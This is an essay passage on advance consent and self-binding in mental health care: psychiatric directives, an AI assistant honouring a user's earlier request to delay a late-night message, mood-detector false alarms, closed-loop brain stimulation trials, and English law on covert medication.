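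The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 respondents gave for their views. In this group, 82% endorsed self-binding, a slightly higher share than among all respondents, partly because neutral respondents were less likely to explain themselves. Among the endorsers, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that depression makes them want to die, but that they don't want to die when they are well. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or avoiding risk, although most academic defences emphasise these.

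The 65 people who rejected self-binding gave several reasons, some of them more than one. About half had practical worries, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the document. One was afraid of being committed to it forever because their family was "very controlling". Two in five thought that their wishes when ill were still valid, and the same proportion saw a threat to their rights or autonomy. One person enjoyed being manic, got a lot done while manic, and considered depression far more destructive. A few wanted doctors to treat the patient's current condition rather than follow "some guess made the previous year".

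The response rate was only 5.6%, counting carers, who had their own questionnaire. Most respondents were white British, female and well educated, and Gergel and colleagues say that people already interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to answer. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea" and asked about respecting an advance care plan that the person no longer agrees with. It didn't mention detention or forced medication, so some people who said yes may have been agreeing to less than P is asking for.

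We therefore can't estimate from the survey what share of people with bipolar disorder want to be bound, but hundreds of them like the idea. Of the endorsers who gave reasons, 36% had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of those who rejected self-binding, so their support wasn't simply naivety about compulsion. This is a fair reason to offer such directives to people who ask for them, though the replies from the other 65 are a good reason never to make them a routine part of care.

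### A message to a former partner

Joanne and Mark separated in the spring. Twice since then, she has messaged him at one in the morning and been ashamed of it at breakfast. One Sunday, she tells her AI assistant, which can send messages for her, "If I try to message Mark after midnight, talk me out of it, even if I order you to stop." On Thursday, at 12:40 a.m., she asks it to send him four long paragraphs. It reminds her of what she said on Sunday. She replies, "I know what I said. Stop it and send the message."

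Joanne isn't ill, and her sadness fits what has happened. She may be tired or have had some wine, but nothing suggests she has lost the capacity to decide whether to write to someone. Precedent autonomy therefore doesn't justify letting Sunday's instruction override Thursday's.

*Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* (Schrage, 2026), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, deals with this kind of conflict. It draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. An AI agent that simply follows orders helps whichever self is typing. In Schrage's example, a finance chief tells an agent to flag any supplier contract that renews at more than 5% above the old price, and then at 11 p.m. orders it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and shows it to the finance chief instead of complying or refusing.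 The paper proposes this approach but has no data on how it works in practice.

| Response | What the assistant does for Joanne | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey | Sends the message | Her request on Sunday has achieved only a reminder |
| Refuse | Won't send it and keeps arguing | It goes on trying to change her feelings after she has told it to stop |
| Delay | Stops arguing and holds the message for a period she chose earlier | She may have an urgent reason to write, or spend the time getting angrier |
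| Record | Notes that her two instructions conflict, and shows her | Someone still has to decide whether the message goes |

Recording the conflict can't settle the matter alone. The finance chief can probably look at the renewal again in the morning, so little happens while the conflict is on record. But Joanne wants an answer now, and holding the message while the assistant records the conflict would itself be a delay.

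In a sample set of instructions in Schrage's paper, the agent asks what has changed when a new order contradicts an old commitment. This is better than just asking for confirmation, which people give without thinking. If Joanne answers that Mark's father has died, she didn't have that situation in mind on Sunday, and the assistant should send the message. If she says that she misses him, that isn't a new circumstance, because she knew on Sunday that she would.

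Joanne is asking for two things that we should consider separately. She wants a barrier to pressing send, and she wants the assistant to keep working on her feelings until she gives up. People often bind themselves in the first way. Gergel and Owen mention Christmas savings accounts, which charge a penalty for early withdrawal. Nobody assesses savers' capacity or keeps telling them how disappointed they'll be in December. An assistant that won't stop trying to persuade her is much harder to live with, especially if it has information about what upsets her.

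So the assistant should stop persuading her as soon as she says "stop", but it can let a short delay finish. It could say, "All right, I'll stop. You asked me to hold messages to Mark for 20 minutes after midnight. I'll send it at one if you still want me to, or now if it's urgent." Before she says "stop", it may remind her once, preferably by showing her what she wrote on Sunday. Her permission to argue doesn't allow the assistant to deceive her, for example by claiming that the message has already gone. If she cancels the whole arrangement on a Tuesday afternoon, the cancellation takes effect immediately, as it does for the patient who makes an appointment.

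Joanne can still pick up her phone and write to Mark herself, so the arrangement binds her far less than the mast bound Ulysses and needs few safeguards. If the assistant controlled every way she had of reaching people, a 20-minute hold would be more serious and an all-night one would be alarming. Standing and Lawlor's argument about the bridge supports only a pause that gives her time to think.

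The record is most useful the next day, when the assistant can show her what happened and ask whether she was glad of the delay. This is Hallich's question, asked early enough for her answer to affect the next occasion. If she resented the delay twice, the assistant should suggest dropping the arrangement. After a month, she may find that she no longer needs it, or that she has stopped trying to resist because the software does it for her. The second outcome is roughly what worries Lundahl and colleagues. The record has to belong to her, because a list of the nights when she was loneliest would be valuable to any company that wanted to keep her talking. Schrage warns that measurement without rules for governing it is surveillance.

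### What a hospital has and a chatbot lacks

Suppose Joanne wanted more than 20 minutes. To hold P to his directive, doctors have to assess his capacity, and they may have known him for years. A chatbot has only what Joanne types. It could ask her whether she understands the consequences of writing to Mark, but the Ulysses example shows that someone can answer such questions well and still be in no state to decide.

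P's assessment also shouldn't depend on one person. The people Potthoff and colleagues interviewed worried that a psychiatrist could wrongly find that someone has capacity or wrongly find that they lack it, and proposed that more than one psychiatrist should judge. Joanne could name a friend to give a second opinion, but at 12:40 the friend is probably asleep. If an employee of the operator gave it instead, they would have to read her private messages, and their company has its own interest in what she does next.

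Stephenson and colleagues recommend independent review while a directive is in use, as long as the review doesn't delay treatment. In Gergel and Owen's scheme, a tribunal or court does the review, so P could complain to someone with the power to order his release. Joanne can complain only to the software that is overruling her, or to a customer service department that may take days to reply.

Developers could supply some of this, such as a log that she can export or a human who answers appeals quickly, but most of it would be missing at night, when she needs it. Until that changes, a chatbot shouldn't override a user for longer than she could comfortably tolerate if the chatbot turned out to be wrong. Someone who needs stronger protection should write a directive with a clinician, and the assistant can have a small part in carrying it out. For example, Colin might agree with his nurse that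 the assistant will contact the crisis team after three sleepless nights, even if he objects at the time. That would be a real Ulysses clause, which his present instructions lack. A person would still assess him before anyone overrode his decisions about treatment.

### False alarms from mood detectors

A mood detector could in principle alert an assistant when a user is becoming ill. Phones and wearables can record sleep, movement, location, typing and speech. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies that related such data to the moods of people with bipolar disorder. People tended to move around less, see less daylight, and sleep later and less regularly when depressed. In mania they were more active, slept less and communicated more.

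Twenty-one of the studies used machine learning, and several reported strong results in recognising or predicting episodes. These results may not hold for other patients, because researchers had usually not tested their models on a separate group. The studies were also small, as the largest had 207 participants and 60% had 50 or fewer. Only nine looked for changes before an episode began, which is when P would want someone to act. Kutcher and colleagues add that remote monitoring has not yet significantly improved patients' outcomes in studies. We therefore have no single accuracy figure to rely on for a new user.

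Even a good detector would have a problem with rare events. Suppose someone has episodes on 3% of days, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% (it raises an alarm on 90% of episode days) and a specificity of 95% (it stays silent on 95% of the other days). Over 1,000 days, there are 30 episode days, and it catches 27 of them. There are also 970 ordinary days, and it raises a false alarm on 5% of those, or about 48.5. That makes 75.5 alarms in total, of which 27 are right:

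27 ÷ 75.5 ≈ 36%

The detector classifies about 95% of all days correctly, but nearly two in three of its alarms are false. Ordinary days are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than correct ones. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.7%.

The result depends heavily on how often the person is ill. If episodes took up a quarter of P's days, the same detector would be right about 86% of the time. Requiring alarms on two consecutive days would also help, but only partly, because a new baby or a heatwave can disturb someone's sleep all week.

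Even a correct alarm, like P's own warning signs, wouldn't show that the person lacks capacity. An assistant could reasonably respond to an alarm by asking how the user has slept, as Colin's does. If it locked her messages instead, the detector in this example would do so on about 18 days a year when she was well, and she would probably uninstall it before it caught an episode.

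## Brain stimulators that adjust mood automatically

A few people with severe depression have implants that stimulate the brain automatically. Electrodes record brain activity, and when an algorithm recognises a pattern linked to low mood, the implant delivers a few seconds of current, sometimes hundreds of times a day. The current is too mild for the person to feel, so a false alarm matters less. Patients give standing consent before surgery and do not decide on each pulse.

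Deep brain stimulation sends current through electrodes placed deep in the brain. Most systems are open-loop, meaning a clinician chooses the settings and the device keeps them regardless of brain activity. A closed-loop device starts or adjusts the stimulation in response to its own recordings of brain activity. According to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025), American regulators have approved closed-loop devices for epilepsy and for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, but none designed for psychiatric illness. Researchers who treat depression with closed-loop stimulation therefore have to use devices built for other purposes.

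### The first personalised case

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes a 36-year-old woman treated at the University of California, San Francisco. Her depression had begun in childhood and had not responded to several combinations of antidepressants or to electroconvulsive therapy.

Surgeons first put in ten temporary electrodes for ten days. The woman repeatedly rated her symptoms, and the researchers had her recall events from her life, watch films and use social media so that her mood would vary. They then looked for brain activity that distinguished her worse periods from her better ones. The strength of fast "gamma" waves in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was enough on its own to identify her state correctly 77% of the time. The researchers also stimulated different places and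 found a site in the brain's reward circuitry where current improved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials.

The right site depended on how she felt at the time. Stimulating a different region, just behind the forehead, calmed her when she was anxious. When she was low in energy, the same stimulation worsened her mood and made her very drowsy, according to Neurotech Reports.

In a second operation she received a permanent device, which for about ten weeks only recorded while the researchers tuned the detector. Then they switched on the loop:

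1. The device measures gamma activity in the amygdala over a sliding window of two seconds.
2. If the activity crosses a set threshold, the device sends six seconds of current, at 1 milliamp, to the site in the reward circuitry.
3. It goes back to measuring, and can repeat the cycle up to 300 times a day, which adds up to 30 minutes of stimulation. The count resets at seven in the morning.

The researchers set this cap because stimulation in the evening disturbed her sleep. The device detected the pattern 468 times on an average day, so it reached the cap on 81% of days, typically at about 7:40 p.m. After that it delivered no stimulation until morning, regardless of how she felt.

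She couldn't feel the pulses. The researchers wanted them to be imperceptible so that they wouldn't interrupt what she was doing. When the researchers doubled the current, she noticed the pulses, and in some tests they helped her less.

Her score on a standard depression scale, where higher is worse, fell from 33 before treatment to 14 after 12 days. Several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. Her score on a shorter scale fell from 12 to 1 by the morning after the loop started. The woman, who uses the name Sarah, told reporters that she had been having suicidal thoughts several times an hour and that they had disappeared, according to Live Science's *A 'pacemaker' for brain activity helped woman emerge from severe depression*.

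This evidence comes from one patient, and the researchers compared real with sham stimulation only in short tests, not over the months in which she recovered. Hope may have contributed to her recovery, since she had been through two brain operations and a long wait. But Scangos and colleagues cite a remission rate of about 3.5% a year for such patients under usual treatment, so she was unlikely to recover by chance the morning after the loop started. They say only a large double-blind trial could establish whether the treatment works.

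### Trials since then

Ordinary open-loop stimulation did little better than sham in the two largest sham-controlled trials, which Krystal, Chang and colleagues summarise in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. In one, with 29 patients, 20% responded to real stimulation and 14% to sham. A response normally means that the patient's depression score has at least halved. In the other, with 90 patients, the figures were 20% and 17%, and the researchers stopped halfway because success looked so unlikely. Krystal and colleagues, who belong to the same UCSF group as Scangos, think these trials failed because every patient received constant current at the same site.

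There is still little evidence that closed-loop stimulation works better. A review from early 2025, *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, found only five studies of it in psychiatric illness, each with one to five participants. Only one of the studies was about depression.

Sarah was the first participant in a UCSF trial that plans to treat 12 people and is still recruiting, according to DataLookout's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression*. Lampert and colleagues describe its final stage, in which each patient spends time on closed-loop stimulation, on bursts at fixed intervals and on sham stimulation, without knowing which is which. The fixed schedule is the comparison most relevant to consent, because if it works just as well, nobody needs a device that continuously monitors a patient's mood. UCSF began a similar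 trial in July 2025 for ten people with bipolar II disorder, in which depression alternates with milder forms of mania. BiotechHunter's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression* lists the same three test conditions.

A hospital in Shanghai has treated more people, though with ordinary stimulation. HealthDay's *Deep Brain Stimulation Yields Improvements in Refractory Depression* (2025) reports that half of 26 patients responded and 35% went into remission while they and their doctors knew the current was on. The patients then had two weeks each of real and sham stimulation in a double-blind comparison, whose results the researchers are publishing separately. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) reports that the team also found a brain signal that followed patients' anxiety from moment to moment and is exploring whether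 it could be used to adjust stimulation automatically.

The newest closed-loop results come from DeepAxtiv, a system that Zhejiang University in Hangzhou unveiled in November 2026. All six patients responded, five went into remission, and the effects appeared within one to eight weeks, according to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026). There was no control group. In one patient, a 30-year-old woman followed for more than 40 weeks, symptoms changed markedly when the team switched the stimulation off and eased when they switched it back on. That is stronger evidence than a comparison of scores before and after surgery, although she may have known when the stimulation was off. The team's leader founded the company that is commercialising the system, and it plans larger trials in 2027.

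These stimulators can run for months in patients' daily lives, and the patients have mostly done very well. But nobody has yet shown that timing the current to the patient's mood helps.

### Who decides how happy the patient should be

In Sarah's case, the target came largely from her. The algorithm learned from her own ratings what a bad period looked like, and the device responds to signs of one; it was not set to make her as happy as possible.

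But a brain signal doesn't show whether sadness is a symptom or a fitting emotion. The researchers had provoked some of Sarah's mood changes with memories and films, so the detector may well respond to ordinary sadness too. If her father died, the device might treat her grief as it treats her depression. She might want that, because someone who was recently suicidal has good reason to leave the current on during a funeral. But asking her beforehand, when she can think about it calmly, would be better.

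In a case from Tübingen, Germany, a patient and his doctor disagreed about the target. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in their 2012 paper *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells it. The patient, a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and needed a new battery for his stimulator. Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten.

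| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts (chosen) | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10, "like being high on drugs" | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day the man said he felt fine but would like to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks, and asked for a higher voltage. Synofzik refused. He explained that constant rapture might be unhealthy and that people's moods need room to rise and fall, so that good events can feel good. The man gave in, went home, and after a while stopped coming to his check-ups.

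Synofzik and his colleagues argue that doctors needn't exceed established therapeutic levels when a patient asks them to, just as patients don't choose their pacemaker settings. The analogy is weak, as Nautilus points out, because few people know how their heart should beat but everyone is an expert on their own mood. The lack of evidence is a better reason to refuse. Synofzik's team didn't think raising someone's happiness this way was inherently wrong, but nobody had shown that it would do the person any good, and the treatment is expensive. The ratings at 5 volts also show how quickly a pleasant setting can become unpleasant.

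It is harder to argue that the current had distorted the man's judgment. He asked at 3 volts, in the state his doctor had just accepted as normal. If he had asked at 4 volts, we could have discounted the request, as we might discount a drunk man's order for another bottle. Synofzik was entitled to refuse, but he might have offered a slightly higher setting for two weeks, with a phone call after a few days and an agreement to turn it down if the man slept badly or started spending wildly. That would have carried some risk, but a man with electrodes in his reward system is also at risk if no doctor is monitoring him.

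Specialists also disagree about the right target. Helen Mayberg, who led the first study of deep brain stimulation for depression, told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. She sees depression as active mental pain, which treatment should remove. Thomas Schläpfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, thinks that its core is an inability to feel pleasure, and he stimulates the reward system to restore it. He would consider a patient who feels neither pain nor pleasure still ill, while Mayberg would consider the treatment complete. So a rule to treat only the illness doesn't determine how the stimulator should be set.

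Letting patients control their own stimulation has gone badly at least once. Nautilus describes a case published in 1986, in which doctors gave a woman with chronic pain an electrode and a button to control it. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. She neglected her family and hygiene, disturbed her heart rhythm, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Her case is a good argument against giving patients unlimited control from minute to minute, but not against letting them choose the target when they are calm, within limits, and with someone who will see them again.

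### What patients say about control

Mayberg's first patient felt a sudden calm on the operating table and compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring after a long winter. The feeling vanished when the current stopped. According to Mayberg, patients feel that she has removed something that was bothering them, not given them something new. One woman with a history of heavy drinking went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel drunk. Mayberg explained that she should expect no further effect, and that it was up to her to fill her life with something.

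Little evidence supports ethicists' worry that stimulation could turn patients into different people. UCSF Decision Lab's *Personality changes in deep brain stimulation* (2018) notes that more than 1,500 papers contain little robust evidence of such changes, though it warns against generalising across different uses of the technique. A 2025 review, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, concludes that changes in personality or identity are uncommon and usually mild, and that many patients attribute them to feeling better or taking less medication. Few of these patients had closed-loop devices, so we know less about how it feels to live with a device that times stimulation automatically.

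The best evidence about automatic adjustment comes from Parkinson's disease, where the target is movement, not mood. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 people who were already stable on constant stimulation. Those who tolerated two automatic modes tried each for 30 days, without knowing which was which, and could then keep the one they chose for another ten months. More than two-thirds preferred automatic adjustment to their old settings, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Letting people choose after living with the options is a good way to get consent for something they can't easily imagine.

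Psychiatric patients currently have less control than this. Lampert and colleagues criticize the borrowed devices for lacking features such as a simple way for patients to switch between preset programs or mark an event. A patient who wants a different setting usually needs the clinic. Giving up the device altogether can also be hard, because removing it requires more surgery. Lampert and colleagues cite a cost of about $75,500 for removing and replacing a device, and describe companies and trials that abandoned patients with implants still in their heads. They want future systems to have predefined safe ranges, alerts, and a fallback mode that takes over if something goes wrong.

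### A companion that adjusts its own replies

Suppose the woman whose sister won't speak to her turns on a setting called "steady" in a companion app. From then on, the software estimates her distress from each message and adjusts the pace, warmth and topic of its next reply. Like Sarah, she makes one decision, and the system then decides each adjustment. The UCSF arrangement suggests what should accompany her decision.

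| | Sarah's implant | An equivalent for the companion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Relief in periods like those she had rated as bad | An aim she picks, such as getting to sleep, and never longer chats |
| Dose | Six seconds at 1 milliamp | A short list of permitted changes, such as slower replies or one suggestion to take a break |
| Limit | 300 bursts a day | Three attempts to soothe her in an evening, then plain replies |
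| Log | Detections, which researchers compared with her daily ratings | A page showing when the software judged her distressed and what it changed |
| Off switch | Clinicians can stop the current without surgery | One word, which works from the next reply |
| Follow-up | Repeated assessments by clinicians | A monthly question about her life outside the app, and a person she can contact |

The log may be the most useful of these. Over two months, Scangos and colleagues found that the number of detections rose and fell with Sarah's own ratings, so they had some reason to trust the detector. An operator could run the same check by asking the woman how she feels before showing her what the software inferred. If the two rarely match, the setting is responding to something other than her distress, and the operator should turn it off.

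The limit is harder to copy because a milliamp is a fixed unit, while replies vary in their effect. One remark about the woman's mother could affect her more than forty gentle replies. Counting the software's attempts to soothe her would still catch the most likely failure, in which it continues all night because she still sounds sad.

The financial incentives also differ. UCSF holds patents on brain stimulation, so the clinical system involves commercial interests too. But extra pulses drain a battery that someone has to pay for, and Synofzik chose 3 volts partly to preserve a $5,000 battery. A companion app's operator may gain from extra conversation, and could use the same distress signal to decide when to offer the woman a subscription. Her consent to "steady" doesn't cover that use.

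The woman needs less protection than Sarah did in two respects: she won't have brain surgery, and she can argue with the app, which is impossible with a six-second pulse of current. But she can respond only to what she notices, and she may miss a slightly slower rhythm, as Sarah might miss a pulse. Sarah's case suggests that standing consent can cover steps a person doesn't notice, as long as she knows that they happen and what they are for, and people accountable to her have set the limits. The app should therefore show when "steady" is on, even if it doesn't announce each adjustment.

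The woman's reason for using such a system is also much weaker than Sarah's. Sarah had an illness that had resisted every other treatment, and she was thinking about suicide several times an hour, while the woman is sad for an understandable reason. Patients also have to be approved by many people before anyone implants a device. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers predict therapeutic outcomes in depression* reports that the Shanghai team screened 524 patients and accepted 26, whereas anyone can turn on a setting in an app at one in the morning. It would be sensible for "steady" to run only at the times she has picked and to expire after a few weeks. If the operator replaces the model, or the software can't tell what state she is in, the system could reasonably fall back to plain replies.

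An operator could also copy the final stage of the UCSF trial. It would give some volunteers replies that respond to their distress, others replies in a constantly calm style, and others plain replies. If the constantly calm replies helped people sleep as well as the responsive ones did, the operator would not need to monitor their moods.

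## Covert medication for people who refuse or cannot consent

Sarah couldn't feel the pulses from her implant, but she knew it was there and had agreed to it. People given covert medication don't know they are taking it. A nurse might crush a tablet into someone's porridge, or a son might stir drops into his father's tea. The drug may be for a weak heart, but it can also be a sedative or an antipsychotic, in which case other people are changing how the person feels without telling them.

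In England, the first question is whether the person has the capacity to decide about the medicine. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care services there, tells staff that someone with capacity may refuse a medicine, even if everyone else thinks the refusal is unwise. Compulsory psychiatric treatment can also override a refusal, but a patient who sees the needle can object and complain to a tribunal, while someone whose medicine was hidden in porridge doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

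### The steps in England

Suppose a woman with dementia spits out her heart tablets every morning. Under the CQC guidance, staff should first find out why. The tablets may taste foul or stick in her throat, and a liquid might help. If she still refuses, staff assess whether she can understand what will happen without the medicine, which they can't judge from her diagnosis alone. The medicine must also be essential to her health and wellbeing, and hiding it must be the least restrictive option left.

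Nobody may decide alone to give a resident medicine covertly. NICE, which issues guidance on health and social care in England, calls in its *Quality statement 6* for a best-interests meeting of care home staff, the prescriber, a pharmacist and someone who can speak for the resident, such as a relative or friend. If the resident has no such person, an independent advocate can give a view, according to NICE's *A quick guide for care home managers and home care managers*. The pharmacist's advice matters because crushing a tablet designed to work over 24 hours can release the whole dose at once.

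The decision covers one medicine at one dose. If the doctor adds a drug or changes the dose, staff must establish the need again and record a new decision. They also write a plan for how they will hide the medicine and what they will do if the patient stops eating. They review the plan regularly. If the patient's capacity comes and goes, they may use the plan only while she lacks capacity.

The rule about new drugs is easy to neglect. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty* describes a court case about AG, a 92-year-old woman whose care home secretly gave her promethazine, a sedating drug, and later diazepam. CASCAIDr's *AG (by her litigation friend the Official Solicitor) v BMBC & SNH* (2017) reports that there was no clear best-interests decision about the diazepam, and no review of the authorisation that allowed the home to restrict her liberty.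 It was also unclear how much her official representative knew. It seems that nobody considered whether giving her the diazepam secretly was justified.

Practice looks better in a recent audit at South London and Maudsley, the hospital trust that helps patients write advance choice documents. *Natural language processing application to identify covert administration of medicines* (Majkic, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit, which used software to search patients' notes for mentions of hidden drugs. Of 43 patients who had received them, 41 had had both a capacity assessment and a best-interests meeting, though staff had contacted a pharmacist for only 77%. The software also found a patient whose family was hiding medicine without health professionals' input or approval. But it can find only cases that someone has written down, and the people who record covert medication are probably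 the ones who follow the rules. *Medicines in health and adult social care*, by the regulator CQC, reports that providers did not always comply with the Mental Capacity Act when they hid medicines.

### How often it happens

The best figures on individual residents are old and come from Norway. *Concealment of drugs in food and beverages in nursing homes* (Kirkevold and Engedal, 2004) covers 1,926 patients and is based on interviews with the carers who knew them best. In the previous week, staff had hidden drugs in the food or drink of 11% of patients in ordinary units and 17% in special dementia units, nearly always as a routine. No Norwegian law allowed the practice, and only 40% of the cases appeared in the patient's records. That share was 57% when a doctor had made the decision and 23% when nobody knew who had made it.

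Carers said they hid drugs because the patient refused them or spat them out (54%) or had trouble swallowing (28%). Trouble swallowing may not require secrecy, since staff can mix a tablet with jam and tell the patient they have done so.

Kirkevold and Engedal also cite an English survey in which 71% of residential, nursing and inpatient units hid drugs at least sometimes. That figure counts units, so it doesn't show how many residents were affected. We also can't assume that staff hide drugs only from people who lack capacity. *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, which draws on interviews with care workers, reports that it was unclear whether the workers used their methods only with residents who couldn't decide for themselves, or whether they had permission each time.

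### A secret that became harder to keep

The English courts have also approved hidden treatment for a young adult. The Court of Appeal's *A (Covert Medication)* (2024) concerns a woman with a mild learning disability and autism who needed hormones to go through puberty. She refused them and lacked the capacity to decide. In 2019 a judge found that her mother was discouraging the treatment and moved the woman into a care home, where she kept refusing. In 2020, after closed hearings that her mother knew nothing about, the judge allowed staff to hide the hormones in her food. Each day staff offered her the tablets openly and, when she refused, crushed them into a meal.

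By 2022 the hormones had taken her through puberty and visibly changed her body. Mr Justice Poole, who had taken over the case, concluded that hiding the drug indefinitely was unsustainable. She still benefited from it, mainly through a lower risk of brittle bones and heart disease, but less than before, and the changes in her body made her more likely to find out. He also pointed out that nobody at the closed hearings had opposed the plan, so there had been no prospect of an appeal court reviewing it.

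In 2024 the judge ordered staff to stop giving A hormones covertly, tell her what they had done, and let her go home. He said the hormones were good for her health but came at "a heavy price in terms of infringement with A's human rights" (quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve). The local authority and A's legal representative appealed, with the hospital trust's support, and lost.

Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist who watched a hearing that October, reports that the woman was living with her mother and taking the hormones by choice. The authorities had predicted the opposite. Four years earlier, lawyers had told the court to treat her mother's claim that she would accept treatment at home with "the utmost scepticism".

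Openness might not have worked in 2020. Attempts to persuade her at home had failed before the move, and six years of court proceedings may have changed her mother's attitude. But nobody had planned how to end the secrecy. Secretly giving someone a drug that lifts their mood would raise the same difficulty, because the better the drug works, the more there is to explain to them later.

### Relief, deception and convenience

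When someone who lacks capacity refuses a drug they need, the alternatives to hiding it are often to leave them untreated or to hold them down. *Covert Treatment in Psychiatry* (Singh, 2008) argues that hiding the drug is usually the least distressing choice. Untreated psychosis brings a risk of suicide and violence. A drug that restores someone's ability to decide may also give back more autonomy than the deception took away.

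The deception causes practical problems as well as moral ones. Latha (2010), in *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*, points out that a patient who doesn't know about a drug may take something else that interacts with it. If the drug makes him stiff or restless, he won't know why. If he discovers it, he may stop trusting his family and his doctors. If he doesn't, he may conclude that he got better on his own and was never ill.

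Staff may also hide drugs because it saves time. *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, a review of earlier research, reports that hiding a dose was considered less invasive and less time-consuming than coaxing or forcing a resident who refused. The same hidden dose can both spare the resident and save time, so it is hard for an outsider to judge a carer's motives. Kirkevold and Engedal found that better-staffed wards hid drugs less often, and that patients who got hidden drugs were more likely to be on antipsychotics and anti-anxiety drugs and less likely to be on heart drugs. We would expect this pattern if staff hid some drugs for the ward's benefit. But patients with severe dementia or aggressive behaviour may be more likely both to receive antipsychotics and anti-anxiety drugs and to refuse them. People at a best-interests meeting could usefully ask whether staff would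 still want to hide the drug if two more nurses were on shift.

Relatives can sometimes catch abuses. *Chemical restraint as behavioural euthanasia* examines seven cases from an Australian public inquiry into aged care. In four of them, staff gave residents drugs to change their behaviour without the family's knowledge and consent. One family became suspicious, asked to see the charts and found the drug. But Kirkevold and Engedal cite research in which relatives were no more worried about mood-altering drugs than staff were, so a family's agreement is a limited safeguard.

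Singh would also allow hidden treatment for some people with schizophrenia who seem to have capacity. He calls them "insight-unconscious" because he thinks they are as unable to recognise their illness as a patient in a coma. English law can lead to a similar result, since someone whose delusions prevent them from weighing the relevant information may lack capacity, but somebody has to assess them. Singh would let a psychiatrist prescribe on a relative's description before meeting the patient, with precautions such as a signed statement, a second relative and, if necessary, a second psychiatrist who hears the same history. He acknowledges that a relative may have an ulterior motive, such as a divorce or a house, but such a relative would probably convince both psychiatrists.

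Singh relies largely on his own experience, in which patients are often grateful afterwards. He suggests that people who campaign against covert medication were often badly treated, already chronically ill or victims of bad intent. If we discount unhappy patients in this way, hardly any evidence could count against the practice.

### Consenting in advance to be deceived

Courts sometimes have to guess whether a patient would have accepted deception. In 2016 Mr Justice Mostyn approved a plan to give HIV drugs to a woman known as AB by deceiving her. Mental Health Law Online's *Information for "Re AB (2016) EWCOP 66"* quotes him as saying that this was "active deception" rather than mere silence, and that it was debatable whether the two differed much morally. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deceiving in the name of best interests* reports that AB had sought HIV treatment and taken it willingly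 while she had capacity. That is good evidence that she valued the treatment, but it doesn't show that she would have agreed to be deceived about it.

In his paper, Singh consents in advance to being treated covertly himself, through a directive he says he has "no hesitation in signing". If he develops a psychosis, loses insight, refuses treatment and becomes dangerous to himself or others, he wants his carers to give him medication covertly. A psychiatrist must judge that no other option is viable. A proxy of his choice makes the decision with that psychiatrist, consulting a second psychiatrist if necessary. Latha contrasts this with the view of the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who wanted people to use advance directives to rule out such treatment altogether.

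In limited ways, people already validly consent to being deceived later. Participants in the UCSF depression trial agree to a period of sham stimulation without knowing when it will come. Singh has capacity when he signs, knows what he is authorising and is under no pressure, so his consent to the start of covert treatment seems valid. It is also better evidence of his wishes than a judge or a relative usually has.

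Under Singh's directive, the patient can't withdraw his consent, because he wouldn't know that his lunch contained medication. A patient held to a self-binding directive can at least refuse out loud, and somebody has to respond. With covert medication, his silence wouldn't show that he still agreed, so other people would have to decide for him whether to continue.

| What he couldn't do | What his directive provides | What it should add |
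| --- | --- | --- |
| Argue that he isn't ill enough | A psychiatrist's judgment that nothing else is viable | An examination in person, and a second opinion every time |
| Recognise side effects | Nothing specific | A named nurse who checks for them, and advice from a pharmacist |
| Question his carers' motives | A condition that they are honest, and a proxy he has chosen | A friend whose job is to argue against continuing |
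| Say when to stop | Treatment until he understands his illness and can consent | A date on which it ends unless the reviewers renew it |
| Find out what happened | Nothing specific | A person who tells him, whether or not he asks |

The friend who argues against continuing would fill the gap that Mr Justice Poole noticed in the closed hearings. The directive's end point also needs rewording. Singh wants covert treatment to last until he is "sufficiently compliant" to understand his illness and consent. But he might recover his capacity and still say no, perhaps because the drug makes him feel dull. The deception should stop when he can decide, whatever he decides. Elsewhere in the paper, he says covert treatment should normally last for days or weeks, but accepts that in very rare cases it may continue for the whole course of therapy, so a directive should state how long it may last.

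People with psychosis sometimes believe that their family is drugging their food. If Singh came to believe this, he would be right, and the directive he signed would prove it. If he asked his wife, she would have to admit it or lie, so he should state in the directive which he wants her to do. He should also state whether he would prefer a hidden drug or an open injection, because some people would choose the injection even if they had to be held down for it.

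A directive like Singh's deserves considerable weight if it includes these additions, at least for a short crisis. Otherwise, it mostly protects the carers by clearing them of blame in advance.

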